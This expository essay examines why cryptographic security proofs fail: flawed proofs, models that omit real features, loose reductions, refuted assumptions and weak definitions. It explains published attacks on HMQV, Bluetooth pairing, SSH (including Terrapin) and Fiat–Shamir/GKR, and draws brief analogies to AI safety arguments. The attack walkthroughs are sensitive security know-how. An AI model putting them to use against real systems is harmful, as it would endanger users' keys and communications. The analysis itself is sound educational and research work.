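Key agreement lets two people settle on a shared secret key over an open line. In one method, MQV, each side must check that the value it receives belongs to the right mathematical group. Without this check, an attacker could send a value from a very small group. If that group has seven members, the victim's reply can take only seven forms, and the attacker learns the remainder when the victim's private key is divided by seven. The attacker can recover the whole key by repeating this with other small groups.

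In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a variant of the MQV key agreement protocol with a security proof. The proof seemed not to need MQV's check that public keys are valid, so Krawczyk dropped the check to save time. Menezes (2005) noted that Krawczyk had presented this saving as proven not to affect security in any way. According to Menezes's paper, *Another look at HMQV*, dropping the check made HMQV insecure, and realistic attacks could recover a victim's long-term private key. Menezes's patched version restored the check and lost the speed advantage over MQV.

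Krawczyk maintained that the basic version of HMQV doesn't need the check and that the proof of its main building block was correct. But he agreed that another proof had relied on an unstated assumption that a received value lay in the right group, and that the check was necessary in a one-message version and whenever an attacker might learn the parties' temporary secrets.

Menezes had helped to design MQV, so he wasn't a neutral critic, but the concession shows that the error was real. The faulty proofs for OAEP and OCB2 gave people unjustified confidence in a design, whereas this one led a designer to remove a working defence against an attack already in the literature.

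Koblitz and Menezes describe a smaller case that can be checked by hand, involving a method for testing many RSA signatures at once. The security proof assumed that all the messages in a batch were different, but the security definition didn't require that. In a simple version of the method, a signature s on a message M is valid if s³ = h(M), where h is a public scrambling function and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by N. To test a batch, the checker multiplies the signatures together, cubes the result, and compares it with the product of the h values. A forger who wants to slip in a message M′ replaces s with h(M′) × s, then adds M′ to the batch three times, each with the "signature" 1. Both sides of the comparison are multiplied by h(M′)³, so the batch passes.

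These four proofs contain similar errors. Each used reasoning that was valid under some condition, and whoever applied it to the full scheme didn't notice that the scheme could violate that condition. Reviewers can easily miss this kind of error when they check each part of an argument separately. A developer who argues that an AI system is safe because each of its safeguards passed its own test should expect similar errors in how the safeguards work together.

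### Ten faulty proofs and how long they lasted

Koblitz and Menezes compiled a table of ten of the most notable faulty proofs, all for schemes that have had practical importance. Most of the proofs appeared at Crypto and Eurocrypt, the field's leading conferences. The delays below are calculated from the dates in the table.

| Scheme | Proof published | Error explained | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
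| OAEP | 1994 | 2002 | 8 |
| Signature schemes | 2002 | 2012 | 10 |
| Identity-based encryption | 2003 | 2005 | 2 |
| Authenticated encryption (GCM) | 2004 | 2012 | 8 |
| Key agreement (HMQV) | 2005 | 2007 | 2 |
| Message authentication (CBC-MAC, EMAC) | 2005 | 2016 | 11 |
| Triple encryption | 2006 | 2009 | 3 |
| Symmetric encryption (XLS) | 2007 | 2014 | 7 |
| Tweakable encryption | 2007 | 2015 | 8 |
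| Building an ideal cipher from a random function | 2008 | 2011 | 3 |

The delays range from 2 to 11 years, with a median of 7.5. (The message authentication row covers two papers, and the delay runs from the earlier one.)

These are dates of formal publication, so they overstate some delays. Shoup circulated his finding in 2000, and Menezes posted his in 2005, the year HMQV appeared. With those dates, the OAEP delay falls to six years, the HMQV delay to less than one year, and the median delay to 6.5 years.

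The table is also biased in the other direction, because any such list leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. Koblitz and Menezes published the table in 2019, so it could include a proof from 2008 only if somebody had found the error within 11 years. OCB2, whose error took 14 years to find, isn't in the table, although Koblitz and Menezes discuss it in the same paper.

The table doesn't show how often security proofs are wrong, because its compilers picked notable failures and didn't count the proofs that held up. The compilers have long criticized how cryptographers use proofs, and other cryptographers have disputed their wider criticism. They also list about 35 other kinds of scheme for which researchers have found faulty proofs. One lets a security chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. Several proofs for that scheme were faulty, and manufacturers had sold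 more than 500 million of the chips.

That is a long list, but cryptographers posted 1,251 papers to the field's main preprint server in 2018 alone. If other experts carefully reread most proofs, the list may include nearly all the errors, which would mean the error rate is low. But there could be many more errors if hardly anyone rereads the proofs. Measuring the error rate would require checking every step in a random sample of published proofs, which machine-checked proofs and AI reviewers might eventually make practical.

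### What the errors turned out to mean

Koblitz and Menezes describe four possible outcomes when someone finds an error in a security proof. Researchers may repair the proof or find another proof of the same result, perhaps after slightly changing the scheme. They may have to settle for a weaker result, with stronger assumptions or a looser reduction. They may find no satisfactory proof but still have a convincing informal case that the scheme is secure. Or someone may find a realistic attack. Koblitz and Menezes advise people to assume the last outcome until they know which one applies.

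The result for OAEP in general is now weaker because it needs a stronger assumption. The result for RSA-OAEP is closer to a repair because it keeps the original assumption, though the new reduction is looser. OCB2, the batch test for signatures and some versions of HMQV were open to attack. None of these schemes ended up relying on an informal argument alone, but RSA-OAEP was briefly in a similar position in 2000. Shoup had a proof sketch for one rarely recommended setting of RSA, and users of the popular setting could point only to the lack of known attacks.

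The previous discussion of mathematics left open whether P(harm | argument flawed) is usually small. For cryptography there is a little evidence. Mridul Nandi of the Indian Statistical Institute has, with various coauthors, found an unusual number of faulty proofs, and Koblitz and Menezes report what happened in ten of these cases:

- In four, somebody repaired the proof or found a correct one.
- In one, the repaired proof gave a weaker bound.
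- In one, the designers repaired the proof by assuming a new kind of scrambling function, but gave no practical example of one.
- In two, new attacks showed that the claimed level of security was false.
- In two, the scheme turned out to be completely insecure. The designers withdrew one of these, XLS, and the other was later modified.

So at least four of the ten theorems were false. Ten is a small sample, and the true share is probably lower, because an error that leads to an attack makes a better paper than one that is easy to fix. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that security claims with flawed proofs will turn out to be true as reliably as Hilbert's theorems did.

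### Whether publishing habits explain the errors

Koblitz and Menezes mostly blame the errors on the way cryptographers publish. Academics need many papers, and conferences have strict deadlines, so authors write and reviewers read in a hurry. Authors usually put long proofs in an appendix, which reviewers aren't expected to read. People who check schemes get very little recognition compared with those who propose them. The number of preprints has also grown, from fewer than four a week in 2002 to 24 a week in 2018.

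The missing step in OAEP's security proof was in the main text, not an appendix, and Bellare and Rogaway openly said there that they were omitting its proof. They put two long proofs in appendices, and Shoup accepted the one for plaintext awareness as valid. A deadline might explain the omission in 1994, but they repeated it in the same words in the longer version they issued in November 1995. They seem to have found the step too obvious to need a proof, and for years most readers evidently agreed.

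If deadlines were the main cause of errors, journal papers should contain fewer than conference papers. Koblitz and Menezes give no error rates for either. At least one of the ten faulty proofs they discuss, a proof for identity-based encryption, appeared in a journal.

The lack of reward for checking proofs is a better-supported explanation, at least for why errors last so long. Many people studied OCB2 during the 14 years its flaw went unnoticed, but they mostly looked for attacks on the scheme or built on its results. Two people found the flaw when they reread the proof, for reasons that had little to do with finding errors. With HMQV, by contrast, Menezes found the problem within months. He knew why the older method included the check that HMQV left out, and he had a personal stake in that method. Paying people to attack accepted proofs would probably shorten the delays, even if authors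 kept making the same mistakes.

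## Correct proofs about an inaccurate model

As far as anyone knows, the security proofs for the systems described next were valid. Attackers exploited differences between the models in the proofs and the real systems, so paying people to reread the proofs would have done little to prevent the attacks.

### Needham–Schroeder: a participant who cheats

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, or fixed sequence of messages, that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. Suppose Alice wants to talk to Bob, and each has the other's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. The core of the protocol has three messages:

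1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob sends back her number and a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Alice's number, so when it comes back she concludes that she has reached Bob. Bob reasons the same way about his own number.

In 1989, Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham published a logic for working out what each participant is entitled to believe after each message. They applied it to this protocol and derived that Alice and Bob would share two secret numbers. Their analysis allowed for hostile outsiders on the network but assumed the participants followed the rules.

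In 1995, Gavin Lowe showed that a dishonest participant could impersonate another user. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Mallory, an ordinary user of the network. Mallory decrypts her first message, encrypts the contents again for Bob, and sends them to him. Bob thinks the message is from Alice and replies with both numbers, encrypted for her. Mallory can't read this reply, so he forwards it to Alice. It contains her own number, as she expected, so she sends the other number to Mallory, encrypted for him. He passes that number to Bob, who is now convinced that he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can ask for a transfer from her account. Lowe fixed the protocol by having Bob include his own name in the second message. Alice would then see Bob's name where she expected Mallory's, and stop.

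Lowe's attack came 17 years after the protocol and six years after the logic. The protocol is only three messages long, so complexity hardly explains the delay. Burrows, Abadi and Needham had openly written that they made no attempt to deal with untrustworthy participants. Assuming that participants were trustworthy was probably more reasonable in 1978, when most people on a network were colleagues, than in 1995.

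### Bluetooth: a missing coordinate

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key by radio. In one common mode, each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner presses OK if the numbers match. The comparison should reveal whether anyone has intercepted and altered the devices' messages.

The key comes from an elliptic curve, which is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 6, where all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Two points can be added to give a third, and multiplying a point by five means adding five copies of it. Multiplication is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to work out the multiplier from the result. One device picks a secret number a and sends the point A = aP, where P is a public starting point. The other picks b and sends B = bP. Both can compute abP, and they use its x-coordinate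 as their key. Each device produces the six digits by applying a hash function (a public scrambling function) to the x-coordinates of A and B and to two random numbers they have exchanged.

Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of this method's security in 2009. He treated the curve as an abstract group, a set of elements that can be added together but have no other structure. These elements have no coordinates, so in Lindell's version the devices hashed the whole of A and B. Koblitz and Menezes identify this as the discrepancy between the proof and the real protocol, where the y-coordinates did not affect the six digits.

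In 2018, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann published an attack in which someone between the two devices replaces the y-coordinate of each point with 0. The x-coordinates stay the same, so the displays still match and the owner presses OK.

A small example, using remainders after division by 11 and the curve y² = x³ + x + 6, shows what happens to the key. The point (2, 7) is on this curve because both sides leave a remainder of 5. The attacker changes it to (2, 0), which is not on this curve but is on y² = x³ + x + 1. The rule for adding points never uses the last constant in the equation, so a device that doesn't check the point will carry on calculating. Doubling a point uses the slope of the curve there, (3x² + 1)/2y. When y is 0, the tangent is vertical and the rule gives the group's zero element. Every even multiple of (2, 0) is therefore zero, and every odd multiple is (2, 0) itself.

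In a real pairing, a device whose secret number is even therefore gets zero, which many implementations store as (0, 0), and its key is 0. Each secret number has a 1/2 chance of being even, so there is a 25% chance that both devices get the key 0, which the attacker also knows. Otherwise they compute different keys and this simple attack fails, although an owner whose devices won't pair will probably try again. In the version Lindell analysed, the six-digit numbers would have differed with probability 0.999999.

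The attack came nine years after the proof, and Koblitz and Menezes report that it worked on all Bluetooth implementations. By 2003, before the proof, cryptographers had published similar attacks that used points off the curve, along with the standard defence of checking that a received point satisfies the curve's equation. The designers of MQV had included a similar check, and Krawczyk had removed it for HMQV. Lindell had justified his work partly by pointing out that attackers often found weaknesses in key exchange protocols that had no security proof, sometimes years after release.

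### SSH: the length of a packet

In February 2002 Dai emailed the group responsible for the SSH standard, describing an attack that could, under some conditions, reveal which of two messages somebody had encrypted. His email prompted work by Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), who proposed several small changes to SSH in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* and proved that the modified versions were secure, even against an attacker who could submit altered ciphertexts.

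SSH sends data in packets. Each packet starts with a four-byte length field, which SSH encrypts along with the rest. The recipient has to decrypt the first block to learn how long the packet is, then wait for that much data before checking the authentication tag that exposes tampering. The 2002 model has no length field. The attacker submits a complete ciphertext, and decryption returns either a message or a single error symbol.

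Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, used the length field to read encrypted data. SSH's usual method of encryption was CBC, in which the sender combines each block of the message with the previous ciphertext block before applying the cipher. Let c be a ciphertext block that the attacker wants to read, and q the ciphertext block before it. If D reverses the cipher, the original message block is

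p = q ⊕ D(c)

The attacker sends c again as the first block of a new packet. If z was the last ciphertext block before the new packet, the server computes

p′ = z ⊕ D(c)

Combining the two equations gives p = p′ ⊕ q ⊕ z. The attacker has seen q and z on the network, so they only need to learn p′. The server interprets the first 32 bits of p′ as a packet length and waits for that much data. The attacker sends the server random blocks, one at a time, until it reports a bad tag. With 16-byte blocks, if the server waited for 20,000 bytes after the first block, the length field must have contained 20,012, because the length includes the first block but not the four bytes of the field. This gives the attacker 32 bits of p′, and therefore 32 bits of p.

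If the server accepted any length, the attack would always succeed, but the attacker would have to send about two gigabytes on average. OpenSSH, the most popular SSH software, rejected lengths above 2^18 bytes and lengths that didn't fit a whole number of blocks. This cut the chance of success to about one in 262,000 (2^18), and every failure ended the connection. But if a program sent the same password each time it reconnected, an attacker with good timing could recover 32 bits of it within 16,400 connections. In tests on an unmodified server, Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times with an easier version of the attack, but never the full 32 in the time they had. The 32-bit attack worked reliably once they altered the server to improve the odds. Few users were in immediate danger, but the theorem was supposed to rule out any such attack.

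One of the variants that Bellare and colleagues had proved secure would have been worse than the original. To stop Dai's attack, it began each packet with a fresh random block, sent unencrypted. An attacker could replace that block with one of their own choosing instead of waiting for a suitable z. If programmers had added this variant to OpenSSH in the obvious way, an attacker could have told two chosen messages apart with certainty. Three other variants with proofs in the same model resisted the new attacks. One was counter mode, in which the cipher encrypts a running counter and the sender combines the result with the message. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) recommended counter mode to programmers in a draft internet standard, writing that SSH software with the recommended changes would "provably resist" several kinds of attack. That advice turned out well, but the theorems did not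 show which variants would resist the new attacks.

The gap lasted about six years. OpenSSH's developers publicly acknowledged the attack in November 2008 in *OpenSSH Security Advisory* (Miller, 2008).

#### Later proofs and the Terrapin attack

Cryptographers responded with more realistic models. In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (2010), Paterson and Watson acknowledged that the attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis and gave a new proof for counter mode. Their model let the attacker deliver a ciphertext byte by byte and included OpenSSH's length checks and error messages, as Paterson later explained in *Secure Channels*. In 2012 Alexandra Boldyreva and three colleagues published a more general model of the same kind. In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues corrected a bug in that model, extended it, and proved the security of several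 newer methods, including ChaCha20-Poly1305, by then OpenSSH's default.

They also broke OpenSSH's repair of CBC. The repaired server waited until 2^18 bytes had arrived and then checked a tag before reporting a bad length, so that all failures would look alike. But if the length was acceptable, the server had already checked one tag before reaching this step. It therefore did two checks after a good length and one after a bad length, and an attacker could measure the difference in time. The 2009 paper had warned that identical error messages might still leave a difference in timing, seven years before anyone published an attack that used it.

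In December 2023 Fabian Bäumer, Marcus Brinkmann and Jörg Schwenk disclosed Terrapin, an attack that deletes messages from the start of an SSH connection without either side noticing. Each side numbers the packets it sends and receives and uses these numbers in the authentication tags, but never transmits them. The count starts during the handshake, before encryption begins, so an attacker can insert a packet that the client counts and then ignores. The client now expects packet numbers one higher than those the server is using. The attacker then deletes the server's first encrypted packet. The next packet has the number the client expects, so its tag is valid. The deleted packet usually lists optional features, and without it the client may use weaker signature methods or leave a defence switched off.

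The Terrapin attack on SSH worked against ChaCha20-Poly1305, which had a seven-year-old proof that attackers couldn't tamper with the stream of packets undetected. The proof covered only the encrypted part of the connection and assumed that both sides' packet counts agreed when it began. An attacker could make the counts disagree during the handshake.

### Fiat–Shamir: a hash function that other programs can run

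Many security proofs use the random oracle model, which replaces the hash function with an imaginary box. The box returns a random output for each new input, and the same output if it gets that input again. Everyone, including the attacker, can use the box, but nobody can look inside. A real hash function, however, is a short public program. Cryptographers who rely on such a proof hope that any attack on the real scheme would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function, which they could then replace.

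The random oracle model is especially important for a technique that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986. Suppose a prover wants to convince a verifier that a program produces a certain output, without the verifier having to run it. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks random questions that the prover can't predict. With the Fiat–Shamir technique, the prover computes each question by hashing everything exchanged so far, so they can write the whole proof alone and send it in one message. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern gave an influential argument that the technique is secure in this model.

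In 1998, Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function. Others later found interactive proofs for which Fiat–Shamir fails in the same way. But all these examples used components designed to fail, and most cryptographers believed that practical systems were safe. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov broke a standard proof system that nobody had designed to fail. The system combines Fiat–Shamir with GKR, a popular method for checking long computations. Researchers had studied versions of it since 2017 and noted that they were secure in the random oracle model, and at least one company had deployed one.

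The attack exploits how the verifier compares outputs. The prover claims that some secret input w makes a program produce a given output, and sends a commitment to w, a short value that fixes w without the verifier having to read all of it. Suppose the output is a pair of numbers (u, v). The verifier represents it as a straight line that has the value u at X = 0 and v at X = 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so if the prover lies about the output, comparing the lines for the true and claimed outputs at a random value r will almost certainly expose the lie.

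Khovratovich and colleagues built a program that makes the lines meet at r:

1. The program treats its input w as the digest, or short fingerprint, of a program.
2. It computes the commitment to w and then hashes the digest, the false output (0, 0) and the commitment. Call the result γ.
3. It outputs (γ, γ − 1).

The program's output, (γ, γ − 1), can never be (0, 0), because γ and γ − 1 can't both be zero. The attacker claims that it is (0, 0) for some w, and uses the program's own digest as w. The digest has to be an input because writing it into the program would change it. The verifier's question r comes from hashing the digest, the claimed output and the commitment, so r equals γ. The line for the true output is γ − X, which is 0 at X = γ, and the line for (0, 0) is 0 everywhere. The lines match at r, so the comparison succeeds every time, and the attacker can complete the rest of the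 proof honestly.

The random oracle model doesn't account for programs that contain the hash function, because a truly random function has no short description and so can't fit in an ordinary program. An attacker can easily write a program that contains a real hash function, and switching to a different hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can include that one instead.

#### How much the attack matters in practice

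The attack requires an odd program that the attacker chooses. People who use the proof system only for simple programs with a standard form, as in some common applications, don't seem to be at risk. The system must also accept programs with enough successive steps to compute the hash and the commitment, and developers can cap the number of steps below that. The company behind Expander, a system that uses this method, introduced countermeasures after Khovratovich and colleagues contacted it.

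Khovratovich and colleagues reply that programs containing these functions are common, because people often use a proof system to check other proofs. They also give a second attack, which turns nearly any program into one that computes the same function but has a backdoor. The backdoor lets the attacker prove any output they like for a chosen input. Comparing the two programs' outputs would never reveal the backdoor, and a reviewer might miss it in a complicated program. The researchers don't know of an attack on systems with the countermeasures, but they say the security of those systems remains an open question.

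Much of this disagreement depends on who writes the programs. An operator who accepts them from strangers has good reason to worry, but the danger is much smaller if the operator's own staff wrote one short program and have read it carefully.

### Could an informed outsider have named the gaps?

Christiano claimed that a layperson with theoretical training could name the gaps in a security proof, and he suggested testing this by comparing a published model of SSH with a modern implementation. The proof might have no serious weakness, or it might have one that people already knew about, that an interested layperson could find with moderate effort, or that only an expert could find. He guessed that people already knew of a serious weakness. If they didn't, he expected that a layperson could find one and that nobody had bothered, since researchers may be unable to publish a weakness without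 an actual attack.

In the case of the 2002 proof, the individual ideas behind the attack were easy to find. James Manger had shown in 2001 that attackers could break implementations of RSA-OAEP by using error messages or the time a server took to reject a ciphertext. In 2002 Serge Vaudenay used error messages to attack CBC, and Antoine Joux and two colleagues studied attackers who deliver data one block at a time. Bellare and colleagues recognised that SSH's decryption could fail in several ways, but their model gave the attacker only one error symbol. The 2006 SSH standard warned programmers that the encrypted length field "requires special care". A reader who compared the standard's packet format with the model could have noticed within an hour that the model left out this field.

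Combining the ingredients was evidently much harder. Specialists had written about each one separately, but nobody reported an attack that combined them until 2008. The 2016 paper by Albrecht and colleagues called the attack "surprising yet simple" and said that all earlier models of this kind of encryption had left out piecemeal delivery. That last claim is a little too strong, given the work by Joux and others, but the 2009 paper explains that none of that work considered errors during decryption.

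This test is too easy in hindsight, because anyone who has read about the attack will think of the length field. Terrapin is a fairer test, since Christiano made his guess in 2021 and nobody disclosed it until 2023. He was right that people already knew of weaknesses outside the proofs. In 2001, for instance, researchers had shown that the timing of keystrokes in an SSH session can reveal information about passwords. A layperson could also have noticed that the 2016 proofs started after the handshake. But noticing this is much easier than finding Terrapin, which the experts who wrote those proofs didn't report.

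| System | What the model left out | What people had written beforehand | Years from proof to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needham–Schroeder | Dishonest participants | The analysts said that they excluded them | 6 |
| Bluetooth pairing | The y-coordinates | General attacks using points off the curve | 9 |
| SSH, 2002 proof | The length field, piecemeal delivery and separate errors | Attacks that used error messages, and studies of delivery by blocks | 6 |
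| SSH, 2016 proof | The handshake | The standard said that counting starts with the connection | 7 |
| Fiat–Shamir with GKR | Programs that contain the hash function | Artificial counterexamples | 8 |

(The last delay runs from 2017, when researchers first described a system of this type.)

In every row, somebody had written down the relevant fact or a related attack before anyone broke the system. This supports Christiano's view that theorists can name the gaps. It also supports his expectation that somebody would have described them in advance, if a general description counts, but most of the cases contradict it if he meant a description of the actual attack. All five cases are well-known failures, so the table would leave out any proof with an equally obvious gap that nobody managed to exploit.

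Christiano's explanation, that builders don't care enough to close the gaps, fits some of this evidence. Many SSH users left known weaknesses unrepaired. An internet scan in late 2015 found about 130,000 OpenSSH servers that were probably still open to the 2009 attack. But the explanation doesn't fit the gaps left by Bellare and colleagues, who wrote their proof to repair SSH, or by OpenSSH's developers, who wrote their patch to stop a specific attack.

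Even a known gap was hard to judge. The 2002 model left the length field out of every SSH variant. The omission was harmless for counter mode but disastrous for the variant with random starting blocks, and somebody had to try to build an attack to find out which variants were at risk.

### Why checking the proof harder does not help

Inoue and Minematsu found the flaw in OCB2 by rereading its proof, but nobody could have found the Bluetooth attack from Lindell's proof without also reading the Bluetooth specification. If his proof had been translated into a form a computer could check, it would have passed, because the version of the protocol in the proof was secure. Similarly, formal checks of processor designs missed the Spectre attacks because their models left out timing.

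Albrecht and colleagues, who found the SSH attack, compared the model with OpenSSH's source code. They went through the code to see which checks it made, in what order, and what an attacker would see after each failure. Seven years later, the 2016 paper listed its description of OpenSSH's encryption methods as a contribution in its own right, because the researchers had to extract it from a large and complicated program before they could prove anything. While doing so, they found a mistake in one method, in which the software computed a packet's tag before decryption but didn't compare it with the received tag until afterwards.

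More detailed models reduce the problem but don't remove it. The model from 2012 had a bug of its own, and the corrected version covered piecemeal delivery but still left out the handshake. Koblitz and Menezes also repeat Brian Snow's observation that a security proof helps attackers by showing them which kinds of attack aren't worth trying. So the longer a proof has been public, the more of the attackers' effort is likely to go into whatever the model leaves out.

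For SSH, reviewers could at least compare the model with a written standard and readable source code. Someone checking the model in a safety argument about a new AI architecture can read the training code, but much of the system's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody wrote and that people can so far interpret only in part.

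## True theorems that promise too little

Even a valid proof about an accurate model can leave users with much less protection than they expect. The reduction may lose most of the security, the problem assumed to be hard may turn out to be easy, or the definition may leave out something users need.

### Loose reductions

Solving the hard problem through a reduction usually costs more than the attack itself. Suppose an attack takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the solution built from it takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′. Koblitz and Menezes define the tightness gap as

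T′ε / Tε′

The full domain hash signature scheme shows where a large gap can come from. A signature on a message m is a number s with f(s) = h(m), where h is a hash function and f is a function, such as RSA, that only the signer can reverse. To prove the scheme secure, we use a forger to reverse f on a given value y. We treat h as random and supply every hash value the forger asks for. Usually we pick s first and answer f(s), so that we could sign that message ourselves, but for one query chosen at random we answer y. If the forger forges a signature on that message, the signature is a number s with f(s) = y, as we wanted. A forger who asks for 2^60 hash values will pick that message about once in 2^60 runs.

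Suppose reversing f takes 2^128 steps. The 2^60 runs must then take at least 2^128 steps in total, so the theorem guarantees only that a forgery takes at least 2^128 / 2^60 = 2^68 steps. A hundred thousand processors, each doing a billion steps a second, would need millions of times the age of the universe for 2^128 steps, but only about 34 days for 2^68. To guarantee that a forgery takes 2^128 steps, the designer would need a problem that takes 2^188 steps, which means longer keys and slower signatures.

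Sometimes the gap comes from the proof rather than the scheme. Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a reduction for the RSA version whose loss depends on how many signatures the signer issues, not on how many hash values the forger computes. If the signer issues 2^30 signatures, the guarantee for the same scheme rises from 2^68 to 2^98 steps.

MQDSS is a signature scheme whose designers reduced its security to the problem of solving quadratic equations in many variables. The reduction was asymptotic, so it covered what happens as keys grow without limit but, as the designers acknowledged, gave no figure for any particular key. They chose key sizes based on the fastest known ways of solving the equations, and submitted a version to the US standards agency NIST with a claimed 128 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take 2^128 steps. In 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed how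 to forge a signature in 2^95 steps, about nine billion times fewer. Their attack still gets exponentially harder as keys grow, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

People took another asymptotic theorem, about the Blum–Blum–Shub random number generator, to mean that the generator could safely output nine bits per round with a 768-bit key. Koblitz and Menezes put those numbers into one of the best concrete versions of the theorem and found that it covered only attackers with a negative running time. They add that standards bodies generally ignore tightness gaps when recommending key sizes.

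### Doubtful assumptions

A reduction to factoring is some evidence of security because many people have tried hard to factor large numbers. Koblitz and Menezes complain that designers increasingly rely on newly invented problems instead. Designers claimed at least 80 bits of security for one encryption scheme based on a special family of quadratic equations, but attackers recovered private keys in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and 30 minutes for another. Another scheme was meant to have 128 bits of security, but attackers recovered its keys in a few seconds. Starting in 2013, researchers proposed four versions of an assumption about a new tool called multilinear maps, and others refuted all four.

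Such assumptions can stand for years before anyone refutes them. In 2001 Claus Schnorr pointed out that one of his signature schemes was secure only if a certain problem about linear equations was hard. Twenty years later, other researchers found a fast algorithm for that problem, which lets an attacker break the scheme when the signer handles many requests at once.

Koblitz and Menezes explain that few people look for such algorithms because the effort may be wasted. A reduction normally works in one direction only, so solving the problem need not break the scheme. The scheme's supporters can then reply that it is still unbroken and publish a new proof from a slightly different assumption.

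#### The Reed–Solomon conjectures

A much larger case involves the proof systems that let a verifier check a long computation quickly. In those built from hash functions, the prover writes out a list of n numbers, which should be the values of a polynomial with k coefficients. The valid lists form a Reed–Solomon code with rate ρ = k/n. A cheating prover's list fits no such polynomial, so the verifier checks a few positions at random. If the list differs from every valid one in a fraction δ of its positions, each check misses the fault with probability roughly 1 − δ.

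To save time, the verifier adds many lists together with random weights and tests only the sum. This is safe if a sum of faulty lists is almost never close to a valid list. Researchers had proved this property, called a "proximity gap", for δ up to 1 − √ρ (the Johnson radius). Many designers assumed that it holds almost up to 1 − ρ.

With ρ = 1/4, each check misses a fault with probability 1/4 if the conjecture is true, but the proven upper bound on that probability is 1/2. Reducing the chance of accepting a false claim to 2^−128 therefore takes 64 checks if the designer assumes the conjecture and 128 otherwise.

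In late 2025, six papers on the subject appeared within a week, and three of them disproved the conjecture in its full form, according to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*. Diamond and Gruen (2025), in *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words*, built codes that violate it. The rates of these codes shrink towards zero, and Diamond and Gruen suggested that a version of the conjecture for rates above some fixed number might still hold. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, refuted three related conjectures and noted that published results already implied one of the refutations. The third disproof is in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (2025), by Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues. Four of these researchers had helped to propose the original conjecture. Kambiré (2026), in *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields*,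 later proved that the gaps also fail just below 1 − ρ for another family of codes.

The practical damage depends on how much of a system's security its designer wants proven. zkSecurity, which audits such systems, estimated that switching to the nearest parameters nobody had refuted would make their proofs at most 2–3% longer. Relying only on proven results would roughly double the proofs' length, consistent with the increase from 64 checks to 128.

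In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, Kadianakis (2025) warned on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. He gave no calculation, and the loss seems larger than zkSecurity's estimate suggests, since 2–3% more checks would make up for only two or three bits in 100. But an attacker who could forge a proof on the Ethereum blockchain could create money from nothing, and the foundation decided to stop relying on the conjectures. It asked development teams for 100 bits of proven security by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) moved the 128-bit deadline to early December in *zkEVM Security Sprint*.

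In August 2026 deployed systems still depended on unproven conjectures for their full 128-bit guarantee, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026). The foundation opened a contest in which people use AI agents to raise the proven security level for one test problem, and a proof checker verifies each entry. Even the usual proven bounds lose log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a list of about a million numbers. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) describes a different way of adding the lists that avoids this loss.

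This episode also shows a benefit of security proofs. The designers had written their assumption down, so other people could refute it, work out which parameters were unsafe and calculate what dropping it would require.

### Definitions that miss the goal

A security definition can be so weak that a useless scheme meets it. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) gives the example of a definition that requires only that nobody can work out the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted would meet this definition, because it reveals nothing about the key.

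Even the classic security definitions for encryption and signatures considered only a single user, but real attackers can target everyone at once. Suppose a billion (2^30) people encrypt the same known message without randomness, each with their own key. An attacker can encrypt the message under one guessed key and compare the result with all 2^30 ciphertexts. Finding somebody's key therefore takes about 2^30 times fewer guesses than finding a particular person's. With 128-bit keys that is still an infeasible 2^98 guesses, but with 80-bit keys it is only 2^50. Koblitz and Menezes list several schemes with single-user proofs that lose security in this way. Similarly, a developer might show that an AI system causes serious harm in at most one conversation in a billion, but a system that holds a billion conversations a day could still do so daily.

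The standard definition of security for digital signatures dates from 1984 and requires that nobody can forge one. At the time, nobody had a reason to claim someone else's signature as their own. But suppose Alice enters an online lottery by signing her chosen number, and will claim her prize by producing her public key. In one RSA-based scheme, her public key is a pair (n, t), and her signature s is valid if s^h leaves the remainder t after division by n, where h is the hash of the message. Bob picks his own n′, computes the remainder t′ that s^h leaves after division by n′, and registers (n′, t′) as his public key. Alice's signature is now valid under Bob's key too, so he can claim the prize without forging anything. In 2015 somebody found this type of attack on a draft protocol from Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for websites. It would have let an attacker obtain a certificate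 for any site, but the developers fixed the protocol before releasing it.

Signatures are meant to stop people from denying what they signed, and Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, describes how this goal depends on what other people believe. Suppose somebody proves that they can either factor large numbers or solve a lattice problem, without revealing which. Anyone whose signature relies on the lattice problem being hard could then claim that it was forged, and outsiders couldn't be sure, even if the problem was still hard.

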